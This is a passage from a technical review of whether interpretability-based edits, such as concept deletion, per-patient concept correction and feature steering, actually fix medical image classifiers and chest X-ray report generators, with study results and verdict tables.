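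The researchers therefore also copied reflections onto every test photograph, so that reflections were no longer linked to the diagnosis. Conditional projection raised accuracy from 57.9% to 63.0% in EfficientNet-B0, but only from 50.1% to 50.3% in ResNet18. In VGG16, conditional projection raised it from 20.1% to 27.4%, while projecting every image raised it to 56.8%. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the condition sometimes fails to trigger when the artefact is present. Loosening the condition would catch more artefacts but also edit more clean images by mistake.

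### Verdicts

The verdicts on inserted artefacts are for penalised fine-tuning, the most successful correction that used a concept direction. For applying projection to every image, the verdict would be "partly" at best, because it reduced clean accuracy wherever it helped substantially.

| Task and artefact | Convolutional networks | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, inserted circle | Partly: the circle still cost 10 to 18 points. | Partly, but barely: accuracy with the circle rose from 27% to 31%. |
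| Endoscopy, inserted timestamp | As predicted: the timestamp cost only 1 point afterwards. | No effect: accuracy with the timestamp stayed at 42%. |
| Chest X-rays, added brightness | As predicted: the brightness cost 1 to 3 points afterwards. | Partly, but barely: accuracy with the brightness rose from 25% to 31%. |
| Skin lesions, natural artefacts | Partly: some networks relied less on the artefacts, but others gained nothing or lost accuracy. | Not tested |
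| Endoscopy, natural insertion tubes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chest X-rays, natural pacemakers | Not tested | Not tested |

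## Deleting named concepts from concept bottleneck models

In several of the earlier edits, the cue probably still reached the output through unlabelled features. A concept bottleneck model seems to prevent this, because it computes its prediction only from the scores of named concepts. An engineer deletes a concept by setting its weights in the final layer to zero. This changes the model for every patient, unlike correcting a score, which changes the prediction for only one.

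Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tested deleting concepts, both alone and followed by two kinds of retraining. Their main benchmark, Waterbirds, consists of composite pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a classifier can label most training images correctly from the background alone. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

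### Six users and two kinds of concept

The tests used two research models, PIP-Net and a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. PIP-Net learns its own concepts, called prototypes, which are recurring kinds of image patch. It uses 100 to 200 prototypes, and users see the ten patches that most activate each one. The post-hoc model starts from a list of several hundred words and phrases, such as "harbor" and "hooked beak". It uses CLIP to score how well each one fits an image, and its final layer uses only 10 to 30 of the scores.

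Six computer science students marked the concepts they considered irrelevant to the type of bird. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo also made its own set of marks for the text concepts. The researchers then deleted the marked concepts, retrained the model in the ordinary way, or retrained it with CBDebug, their method for using the marks during training. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with standard deviations.

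| | Picture concepts, marked by users | Text concepts, marked by users | Text concepts, marked by GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 25.8% ± 3.0 |
| Deletion only | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 2.5% ± 1.1 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 38.0% ± 5.5 |
| Deletion and CBDebug | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 58.3% ± 6.0 |

The users' results come from six sessions on three trained copies of each model, so the averages are rough. After the users deleted text concepts, the standard deviation of accuracy was larger than the average. Because accuracy cannot fall below zero, a spread that wide means at least one session ended above 25.8%, the average starting point, so deletion did not always do harm. The harm is much clearer with GPT-3.5-turbo's marks, because all three copies ended close to 2.5%. The 2.5-point gain for picture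 concepts is no larger than the variation between copies.

The users agreed with each other on 97.9% of the picture concepts but only 51.4% of the text concepts, so some marks on text concepts must be debatable. But bad marks do not explain the collapse. GPT-3.5-turbo marked more concepts than the users did on average. Its marks gave the worst result after deletion and the best results after both kinds of retraining, although the differences after retraining are within the spread.

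### When little other evidence remains

Enouen and Galhotra describe two ways deletion can fail. The model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concepts that it cannot do the task without them, or the remaining concepts may carry part of the deleted signal.

Suppose a model classifies a bird as a waterbird when 4 × water + 1 × hooked beak is greater than 2, where each concept is 1 if present and 0 otherwise. A hook-beaked waterbird on water scores 5, so the model classifies it correctly. A landbird on water scores 4, so the model misclassifies it because of the background. An engineer deletes "water" to remove the background's influence, and the landbird then scores 0 and is classified correctly. But the hook-beaked waterbird now scores only 1 on any background, and the model classifies every waterbird as a landbird. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would fix this.

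*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports this pattern on the same benchmark. When the researchers removed the weights of background concepts without retraining, accuracy rose by 39.7 points on landbirds over water, but fell on waterbirds by 53.2 points over water and 23.2 points over land. The gap between the two waterbird groups shifted by 30 points, so the model was relying less on water backgrounds to recognise waterbirds, but it had also stopped recognising many of them.

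Something similar probably happened when Enouen and Galhotra tested a classifier of hair colour. Deleting concepts reduced its average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. Before deletion, the model's main evidence for dark hair included "male face", "box" and "building". Without such concepts, it may have classified nearly everyone as blonde.

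The text model is vulnerable to this kind of failure because its list of concepts is short. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that PIP-Net is less vulnerable because it has many more concepts to use.

An earlier study, *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), had more encouraging results. It tested ten cases in which a known misleading concept accompanied one class in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. Simple edits to the concept weights improved accuracy almost half as much as fine-tuning the model on images like the test set. One of these edits rescaled the remaining weights after deletion to correct the imbalance between classes that deletion can create. Deleting one known concept is also less drastic than deleting every concept that a user finds suspicious.

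### How background concepts came back

Ordinary retraining can correct the balance between the answers, but it uses the same biased pictures, so the model can pick up new concepts that reflect the same bias. Before retraining, the text model's five strongest concepts for waterbirds included "harbor" and "lake", and those for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and ordinary retraining, "water" appeared in the waterbird list and "bamboo" in the landbird list. On a benchmark of cats and dogs, where the misleading cue was an indoor or outdoor setting, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase".

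The users had seen only the concepts the model was already using. Hundreds of others remained in its list with a weight of zero, and retraining could give them nonzero weights. Blocking "lake" achieves little if "water" is available and predicts the answer almost as well.

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, found similar substitutions with a method that looks for misleading concepts during training. They removed "bamboo" and "forest" from its list to test whether it could still find the problem. The method selected "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, probably because these concepts share properties such as leaves or greenness. The overlap helped their method, which needs only some description of the background to counter it. But it also means that when an engineer deletes a concept, the model can still use the background through related concepts.

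Concepts named for a bird's features may also encode the background. After ordinary retraining, "green primary color" became one of the strongest concepts for landbirds. The phrase is supposed to describe plumage, but CLIP could also give a high score to a brown bird among leaves. Nobody tested this by changing the background behind the same bird. If the score does depend on the leaves, the label is wrong, and a user who decides what to delete by name will leave the background cue in the model.

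In PIP-Net, the researchers retrained the whole network, so the prototypes could change. Worst-group accuracy was 72.5% after ordinary retraining, slightly lower than after deletion alone. The network may have relearned the backgrounds, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Judging every neuron before retraining

Retraining on biased pictures can still work if people review everything that the final layer could use. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, did this with CRAYON, a method for ordinary image classifiers. For each of the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds, they found the three image patches that activated it most. Crowd workers answered whether each patch was on the bird's body. The researchers pruned the 1,034 neurons for which most answers were "no",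 then retrained only the final layer.

Pruning with further training raised worst-group accuracy from 28.35% to 68.97%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points over five runs. Further training without pruning gave 22.49%, so the extra training does not explain the gain. In another version, workers also judged heatmaps of the image regions the model was using, and their answers were used in training to change which regions it used. Adding this to pruning raised worst-group accuracy to 76.04%.

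The final layer could not replace a pruned background neuron with an unreviewed one, because people had reviewed the entire layer. Pruning was much less effective when Lee and colleagues used judgements on only some of the neurons, and it reached its full benefit only when people had judged most of the layer. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* supports the same explanation, since worst-group performance rose by 6 to 13 points after its models were retrained using only bird concepts.

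Lee and colleagues report no result for pruning without retraining, so we do not know whether pruning alone would have made this classifier one-sided too. They also ran no random control, so part of the gain may have come simply from giving the final layer fewer neurons.

The method raised accuracy only from 78.27% to 78.61% on a nine-class benchmark of everyday objects with backgrounds shuffled between images. Lee and colleagues note that a concept can be irrelevant to one class and useful for another. Pruning a neuron removes its concept for all nine classes.

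### Retraining guided by the deleted concepts

CBDebug lets the final layer choose among the remaining concepts, but changes the training data so that backgrounds predict the answer less well. It has three steps.

CBDebug first labels the training images automatically by running each one through the original model and recording the scores of the deleted concepts. If a user deleted "lake" and "forest", each image gets two scores, v, that describe its background.

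The second step is to reweight them. CBDebug pairs each image's v with its correct answer y, then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the answers at random. Shuffling breaks any link between background and bird. A small classifier learns to tell the two sets apart and outputs η(y, v), the probability that a pair came from the shuffled set. The image's training weight is

u = η(y, v) / (1 − η(y, v))

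For a perfect classifier and two sets of equal size, this is u = p(y)p(v) / p(y, v), the frequency the pair would have without the link divided by its actual frequency. Waterbirds on land, for example, appear in 56 of the 4,795 training images. The set has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,554 land backgrounds, so without the link we would expect 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 ≈ 825 such images. The ideal weight is 825 / 56 ≈ 14.7. Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights that CBDebug assigned from one user's marks:

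| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights weaken the link between bird type and background but don't remove it. Before weighting, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds were on land. After weighting, the shares are about 39% and 88%. They would have to be equal for the background to carry no information about the bird. One likely reason for the remaining gap is that the concept scores identify the backgrounds imperfectly.

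The third step is to augment the images, mainly those with low weights, whose backgrounds match their birds. An image's chance of being altered is

p = ((highest weight − u) / (highest weight − lowest weight))^γ

where γ is usually 2. A larger γ protects more of the unusual images from alteration. For the text model, CBDebug blends 75% of the original image with 25% of a generated picture of a deleted concept. A waterbird on a lake might get a faint overlay of bamboo, and the correct answer remains "waterbird". For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches that activated the deleted prototypes.

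With text concepts on Waterbirds, reweighting alone did slightly better than the full method with the users' marks (55.6% against 51.9%). With picture concepts, reweighting alone did worse (74.2% against 79.4%). The augmentation therefore seems to help PIP-Net, but its value for the text model on this benchmark is doubtful.

### A skin model that started below chance

Enouen and Galhotra also applied the method to a text-concept model that separates benign from malignant skin lesions in ISIC photographs. GPT-3.5-turbo marked the concepts. The researchers measured how well the model ranked malignant lesions above benign ones using AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the label tests, with chance at 50.

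| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
| Deletion only | 41.7 ± 16.9 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
| Augmentation without reweighting | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
| CBDebug | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

The starting model was worse than chance because of how the test was built. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, marked seven artefacts in the photographs, including rulers, ink, hair and dark corners. They divided the photographs into "trap sets", which reverse the link between artefacts and diagnosis from training to testing. If rulers mostly accompany malignant lesions in training, they mostly accompany benign ones in the test, so a model that relies on rulers will rank many lesions the wrong way round. One of their networks scored 44.7 on the trap test but 72.2 on photographs from a different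 collection, so a model can score below 50 and still have learned something about lesions.

A model that gave every lesion the same score would get 50. The rise from 39.3 to 50, which is more than half of CBDebug's improvement, could therefore come from ignoring the artefacts without getting any better at recognising cancer. CBDebug's final score is less than one standard deviation above chance. Deletion alone changed the score by 2.4 points, which is small compared with the spread of 16.9.

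The concept names also identified the artefacts poorly. The list consisted of textures, such as "stripes" and "dotted", and eight clinical signs. Wu and colleagues found that "stripes" represented rulers in their own skin model, because their list had no word for rulers. But "stripes" can also describe the streaks in some melanomas. GPT-3.5-turbo received only the word, so it could not determine whether the concept tracked rulers or streaks in this model.

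### Disabling prototypes in medical images

Two years earlier, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, had much more success with deletion on skin photographs. In their version of ISIC, half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. Using outlines of the patches, they counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where it was active overlapped a patch. They found 43 such prototypes and set their weights to zero, without retraining.

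| Test photographs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, no patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Pasting a patch into the image lowered the model's accuracy on malignant lesions by 58 percentage points before the deletion and by less than 4 after it. Out of 361 malignant photographs with a patch, the model would detect about 33 cancers before the deletion and about 237 after it.

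The deletion had several advantages over the one in the Waterbirds text model. Nauta and colleagues checked the prototypes wherever they were active, not only in the strongest exemplars, so they were more likely to find duplicates. The coloured patches are also separate from the lesions. The 75 prototypes that remained in use provided enough evidence to correctly classify almost all the benign lesions with patches.

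After the deletion, the model still did 6 points better on benign photographs with patches than on those without. The lesions in the photographs with patches may be easier to classify, or the photographs may share some other cue that would be hard for a person to notice, such as a type of camera.

Removing images instead of prototypes was less effective in a later study. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that named concepts such as "orange circular marker" in ISIC photographs without a list of known artefacts. The researchers used these concepts to filter out images with patches, then retrained the classifier. Before filtering, pasting in a patch caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant lesions that the model had classified correctly, compared with 59.9% after retraining. The filter found 83.4% of the images with artefacts, so about one in six remained in the training data, and the model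 could still learn from them to associate patches with benign lesions. The two studies used different models, so the comparison does not show that deleting prototypes is better in general.

Nauta and colleagues also trained PIP-Net as a clinical research model to detect hip fractures in X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence of a fracture, 20 were active only on a view that the emergency room takes when a patient cannot move. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so a model can use the view to predict a fracture without detecting the break itself. When the researchers disabled these prototypes, the model gave a score of zero to about half of the images with that view because it had no other evidence for them.

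PIP-Net treats a score of zero as an abstention, so a doctor would at least know that the model had made no prediction. The Waterbirds text model makes a prediction even when its evidence is gone. Nauta and colleagues do not report accuracy on the other half of the emergency images.

An editing tool can also warn the user before a harmful deletion. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents such a tool for networks like PIP-Net. It keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates the whole set of final layers whose loss on the training data stays below a limit. When a user deletes a prototype, the tool searches this set for a final layer that gives the prototype zero weight, and adjusts the other weights to match. If no such layer exists, it does not make the deletion. In a test with 31 laypeople and a bird classifier, setting the chosen weights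 to zero reduced accuracy by 6.4 points on average, while using the tool for the same deletions reduced it by 0.5 points.

The researchers also edited a model that sorts skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They chose ten of its 21 prototypes to delete because each either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The tool allowed nine of the deletions, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. It blocked the tenth, and when the researchers forced that deletion through, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

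The prototype that the tool would not remove might have been a useful clinical sign that looked irrelevant, or a misleading cue that worked well on this dataset. The tool's limit depends on the training data, so it would tend to keep either one. A warning is a reason to investigate and perhaps retrain, but it does not prove that the user misjudged the prototype.

### Verdicts

For Waterbirds, the verdicts depend on worst-group accuracy, which deletion was supposed to raise. "Opposite" means that this accuracy fell, not that users chose the wrong concepts. A user is right to delete "lake", because a lake is irrelevant to what kind of bird is swimming on it, but the deletion can still lower accuracy if the model never learned enough about the birds.

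| Edit | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, picture concepts deleted | Partly | Worst-group accuracy rose by 2.5 points, which could be chance. |
| Waterbirds, text concepts deleted | Opposite | Worst-group accuracy fell from 25.8% to 13.9% with users' marks, though not in every session, and to 2.5% with GPT-3.5-turbo's. |
| Waterbirds, neurons pruned with CRAYON | Partly | Worst-group accuracy rose to 69%, but only the combination with retraining was tested. |
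| Skin photographs, text concepts deleted | No effect | AUROC stayed below chance, and the change was far smaller than the spread. |
| Skin photographs, patch prototypes disabled | As predicted | The cost of a pasted patch fell from 58 points to less than 4. |
| Skin photographs, nine prototypes deleted with a warning tool | Not tested | Accuracy held up, but nobody measured the influence of the unwanted cues. |
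| Hip X-rays, emergency-view prototypes disabled | Partly | The model lost the shortcut, but had no answer for about half of the affected images. |

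## Correcting one patient's concepts in knee and chest X-ray models

A radiologist can correct one patient's score for a concept during diagnosis, instead of deleting the concept for every patient. For example, she can raise a low "bone spur" score if she sees a spur on the X-ray.

Correcting a concept's score helps only if the radiologist enters the right value, the new score changes the prediction, and the change brings it closer to the truth. Most studies take the corrections from recorded annotations instead of having a radiologist enter them. All the systems in this section are research models.

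### Ten findings on a knee X-ray

Koh and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2020, on 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Their model predicts ten findings and computes a severity grade from 0 to 3. The findings are bone spurs at four places in the knee, hardened bone at four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides.

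A program simulated each correction by replacing a predicted finding with the value a radiologist had recorded for the same X-ray. It always started with the finding whose correction had helped most on validation images. Two corrections reduced the typical error (root mean square error) from just over 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

The researchers trained the model in three ways. In the independent version, the final stage learns from the recorded findings. In the sequential version, the final stage learns from the first stage's predictions. In the joint version, both stages train together, and a weight λ sets how much accurate findings count relative to an accurate grade. Without corrections, the independent version had a slightly higher error (0.435, against 0.418 for the other two). It had the lowest error once the program had replaced all ten findings, because its final stage had learned from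 recorded values.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models on the same data in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). The final stage of the independent version had an error of 0.44 when given predicted findings and 0.16 when given all ten recorded findings.

The simulation was easier than real use in two respects. First, radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so someone who can supply all ten hardly needs the model. The drop after two corrections is therefore more informative than the drop after ten. Second, the dataset's organisers assessed bone spurs and hardened bone only in people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. A simulated correction to zero can therefore reveal that the person never had arthritis, which a radiologist could not know from one X-ray. Koh and colleagues do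 not report how much of the improvement came from these zeros.

### A correct value that makes the prediction worse

Corrections did not help every version of the knee model. In one version, Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, so that joint training put much more weight on the grade than on the findings. Replacing that version's predicted findings with the recorded ones slightly increased the error.

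Concept leakage can cause this. A score leaks when it carries information beyond the concept in its name. For example, suppose a model has only one concept, "bone spur", and predicts a grade of 3 × score:

| Knee | True value of "bone spur" | Model's score | True grade | Predicted grade | Predicted grade after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spur, normal joint space | 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 2.1 | 3 |
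| Spur, narrowed joint space | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The spur score of 0.7 encodes a normal joint space, for which the model has no concept, but it can be mistaken for doubt about the spur. A radiologist who sees an obvious spur will correct the score to 1. Although her value is right, the correction increases the model's error from 0.1 to 1 grade.

Joint training favours such scores because they improve the uncorrected predictions. If the score could only be 0 or 1, both knees with a spur would get the same grade. If the two kinds of knee were equally common, the best single grade would be 2.5, which is wrong by half a grade for each. The leaky model's predictions are more accurate than that until someone corrects its score.

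According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage was first demonstrated in joint models, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) later demonstrated it in sequential ones. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the example but also make the uncorrected predictions worse.

Margeloiu and colleagues measured leakage by training knee models with one finding at a time. They compared each model's error with that of a predictor that used only that finding's recorded value.

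| Source of the findings | Error with one finding (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Recorded values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as well from one finding's score as from ten, and far better than the finding's true value allows. The score must therefore contain much other information about the knee. Margeloiu and colleagues did not correct any scores, but in their table the joint model's error for one finding was 0.44, compared with 0.80 using the recorded value. Replacing the score with the recorded value would remove everything else it encoded, so the error would probably rise to about 0.80 or more.

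One-concept models are an extreme case because all the information about the grade has to pass through one number. Koh and colleagues used the same λ of 1 for their joint model with ten findings. Correcting that model reduced its error, so a model can leak and still benefit from corrections.

The right number to enter for a correction is not always obvious. In a bird classifier that Koh and colleagues also tested, the final stage takes logits as input, and logits have no fixed value for "present". They entered the 95th percentile value from the training data. A joint version that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but without corrections it misidentified 22.4% of birds, compared with 19.9% for the version with logits.

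A correction can also do harm without any leakage, if two mistakes had been cancelling out and a busy clinician fixes only the one she notices. Suppose the grade is the sum of two findings whose true values are 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The total is 1, which is correct. If the clinician corrects only the second finding, the total falls to 0.4. Correcting both brings it back to 1. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from another study that correcting only some of the wrong concepts can leave a prediction worse than correcting none.

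### Making chest X-ray classifiers correctable

Ordinary X-ray classifiers have no concept scores to correct. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, add them after training. They first fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concepts from the activations z in one layer. When a user enters the concept values c′, a program searches for new activations z′ that minimise

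w × (the probe's error in predicting c′ from z′) + distance between z and z′

The first term makes the activations match the user's correction, and the second keeps them close to their original values. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms. The remaining layers then compute a new prediction from z′.

The researchers tested this on two public collections, using 54,276 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 49,408 from CheXpert. The classifier predicts whether an X-ray shows any abnormal finding. The 13 concepts are more specific labels, such as a fracture or fluid in the lungs, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. Entering the true concept values did not improve the original classifier's predictions, although this should have been an easy test because an X-ray with a fracture has an abnormal finding by definition.

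A probe can detect a concept from activations that the later layers ignore. The editing method may add to the problem. Laguna and colleagues used a linear probe here, so the search moves the activations along the probe's weights. The work on artefact directions showed that the weights that best detect a concept can be a poor guide to how the activations change when the concept is present.

To fix this, Laguna and colleagues retrained the later layers. They applied simulated corrections to a small annotated set of X-rays and adjusted those layers until the edited activations led to the right answer. They measured success as "intervenability", the average loss before a correction minus the average loss after it. Corrections visibly improved the retrained classifier's predictions, and it outperformed a concept bottleneck model trained from scratch. Retraining did not reduce the classifier's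 accuracy when no corrections were made. Without them, its AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original classifier and 0.765 for the bottleneck model.

However, the retrained layers have learned what each named finding implies. They can respond correctly to "fracture" even if the original classifier never used fractures, so a successful correction does not explain the original classifier's mistake. The labels may also make the method look better than it is, because the same program extracts both the concepts and the answer from the same report, and an error in reading the report could affect both.

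Laguna and colleagues also converted the trained classifier into a concept bottleneck model, without retraining the layers that process the image. Correcting this version's concepts helped slightly, did nothing or made predictions worse. The researchers suggest leakage as a possible reason, citing Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022). Corrections also made this kind of model's predictions worse on artificial data where it had only 30 of the 120 concepts that determined the answer. When concepts are missing, a model can predict better if its scores carry extra information, like the joint space in the bone-spur example.

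### Fewer harmful corrections, but less help

An average improvement can hide patients whose predictions got worse. Lai and colleagues therefore count the two effects separately. If Δ is the model's loss after a correction minus its loss before, then

harm = average of max(Δ, 0)

gain = average of max(−Δ, 0)

and the average loss after correction equals the loss before, plus harm, minus gain. A model that ignores every correction has no harm, but no gain either. Anyone who judges models by harm alone would prefer it to a model that usually benefits from corrections and occasionally suffers.

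They found a milder form of this in breast ultrasound. Two experienced readers described each lesion using six properties, such as its margin and orientation, without seeing the diagnosis, and a senior reader settled disagreements. A program used these descriptions to simulate all 62 ways of correcting some but not all of the properties. They compared models trained to minimise the average loss over possible corrections with models trained to minimise the largest. Training for the worst case reduced harm, but it reduced gain even more in all 21 combinations of training and test data.

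Worst-case training raised the loss after correction by 0.009 when the models were trained and tested on one hospital's images, so the probability given to the right diagnosis was typically about 1% lower. When the models were trained on two public collections and tested on the hospital's images, the loss rose by 0.179, making that probability about 16% lower. Lai and colleagues gave both models the same predictions before correction, so these figures compare how the models respond to corrections, not their overall performance.

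In other simulations, the benefit varied by task. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), replacing only the wrong concepts raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that corrections do not consistently help on medical images that differ from the training data.

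Replacing the learned final stage with clinical rules would make the effect of a correction easier to predict. *TRACE* (2026) does this for brain tumour scans. It predicts measurements such as tumour volume, computes the percentage change between scans and applies the standard criteria for treatment response. For one patient whose tumour had progressed, the model predicted a complete response, and correcting two volumes changed the prediction to progression. The rules use the volumes only as volumes, so a hidden second meaning cannot affect the result, but one example does not show how often such corrections succeed.

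### When people make the corrections

All these simulations assume that someone knows which scores are wrong. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), the model predicts 11 concepts with an average accuracy of 81.4%, so about two are wrong on a typical X-ray. A radiologist would have to check all 11 to find them.

In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) had a medical student correct a chest X-ray model that detects tuberculosis. The model compares parts of the X-ray with stored examples of each concept. If the student rejects a concept, the program sets all of that concept's similarity scores to zero. The student worked only on undecided cases, where the probabilities of the two leading answers differed by less than 0.3.

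Rejecting concepts raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, from 94.4 to 95.1. Drawing boxes around areas to use or ignore raised it to 94.7, and doing both raised it to 94.9. Only one student made the corrections and the differences are small, so these results are weak evidence about which method works best. The student could remove concepts but not add ones the model had missed, and Huy and colleagues do not report how many of the rejections were right.

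In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 practising clinicians (doctors, consultants and trainees) with dermatology expertise. Each diagnosed ten skin photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The clinicians saw a model's diagnosis and its scores for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change the scores with sliders.

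Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes to about 32 of the 120 readings. Roughly half the changes looked like corrections, in which the clinician moved a slider once, to nearly 0 or 1. The rest looked like tests of how the model would react. The concepts' precision and recall, measured against the dataset's annotations, mostly stayed the same or rose, which is some evidence that the clinicians entered sensible values.

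The diagnoses did not improve to match. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's answer, and its accuracy mostly did not improve. On the readings with changes, the model's answer agreed with the clinician's 65.6% of the time both before and after the changes. Clinicians who used the sliders were right on 78.6% of images, compared with 78.0% for those who did not use them.

Furby and colleagues conclude that the model does not weigh the concepts as clinicians do. But the study was too small to rule out a benefit from correcting concepts. The model was already right on seven of the ten images, so corrections could fix only three, and the clinicians chose whether to use the sliders.

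*Beyond Explanation* (2026) also involved experts, who evaluated a model's predictions and simulated changes to its concepts on ovarian ultrasound images unlike its training data. For chest X-rays, the researchers instead checked the predictions against the written reports. Neither check measures whether a clinician at work would notice a wrong score and correct it.

### Verdicts

Each verdict is about whether replacing concept scores brought the diagnosis closer to the truth. No study has tested whether clinicians supply correct values for knee and chest X-rays. The simulations used recorded values, and the only study in which a person made the corrections did not check whether they were correct.

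| Model | Did the output change? | Did it move towards the truth? | Did clinicians enter correct values? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays, λ = 1 | Yes | Yes, on average: two corrections cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 | Not tested | As predicted |
| Knee X-rays, λ = 0.01 | Yes | No: the error rose slightly | Not tested | Opposite |
| Chest X-rays, original classifier | Not reported separately | No improvement | Not tested | No effect |
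| Chest X-rays, retrained classifier | Yes | Yes, on average | Not tested | As predicted |
| Chest X-rays, tuberculosis | Yes | Slightly: F1 rose by 0.7 points with one student | Not tested | Partly |
| Skin photographs, 12 clinicians | Seldom: 14 of 93 changes | No clear improvement | Mostly, judging by the dataset's annotations | No effect |

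## Steering chest X-ray report generators and pathology models

A report generator writes several sentences of findings from a chest X-ray. It can report a finding that isn't there, miss one, or get its location or severity wrong, so an edit that prevents one kind of mistake can cause another. All the medical models in this section are research models.

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) made the most direct use of feature labels. A language model wrote a description of each SAE unit from radiologists' reports, and the system compiled the descriptions into a report for each new X-ray. A wrong label therefore puts a wrong statement into a patient's report. Later researchers instead steered models that already write reports.

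### Steering MAIRA-2 by label

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units on the middle layer of MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray report generator. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, labelled nearly all the units only from the text on which they were active, not the X-rays. In a detection test, 1.8% of the units had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

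The researchers wanted to test steering at its best, so they chose 67 units, most with F1 scores above 0.85. For 7,906 X-rays, they added each unit's direction, multiplied by 10, to the activations at every token (a word or part of a word). GPT-4o then compared the steered reports with the originals.

No unit produced only the change its label predicted in more than 11.3% of reports. About 35% of reports did not change, and unrelated changes were more common than intended ones. For example, amplifying a unit labelled as notifying someone of findings by telephone added a collapsed right lung and fluid around the left lung to one patient's report.

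A change that fits the label perfectly can also be a clinical error. In one report, amplifying the unit with the 11.3% result, labelled "clear lungs", replaced a new opacity, described as a possible pneumonia, with a statement that the lungs were clear. GPT-4o gave this edit full marks for the intended change and found no unrelated changes, even though the edit hid a possible pneumonia if the original report was right.

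Bouzid and colleagues saw no strong link between a unit's label score and how well steering worked, but all 67 labels scored above 0.7, so the experiment could not show whether poorly labelled units do worse. How often a unit was active predicted steering success somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.40 among 50 units. The researchers did not steer with random directions for comparison.

### Choosing features by their effect

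In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (May 2026), Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues chose features by measuring the effect of switching them off. They steered the report generators RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne.

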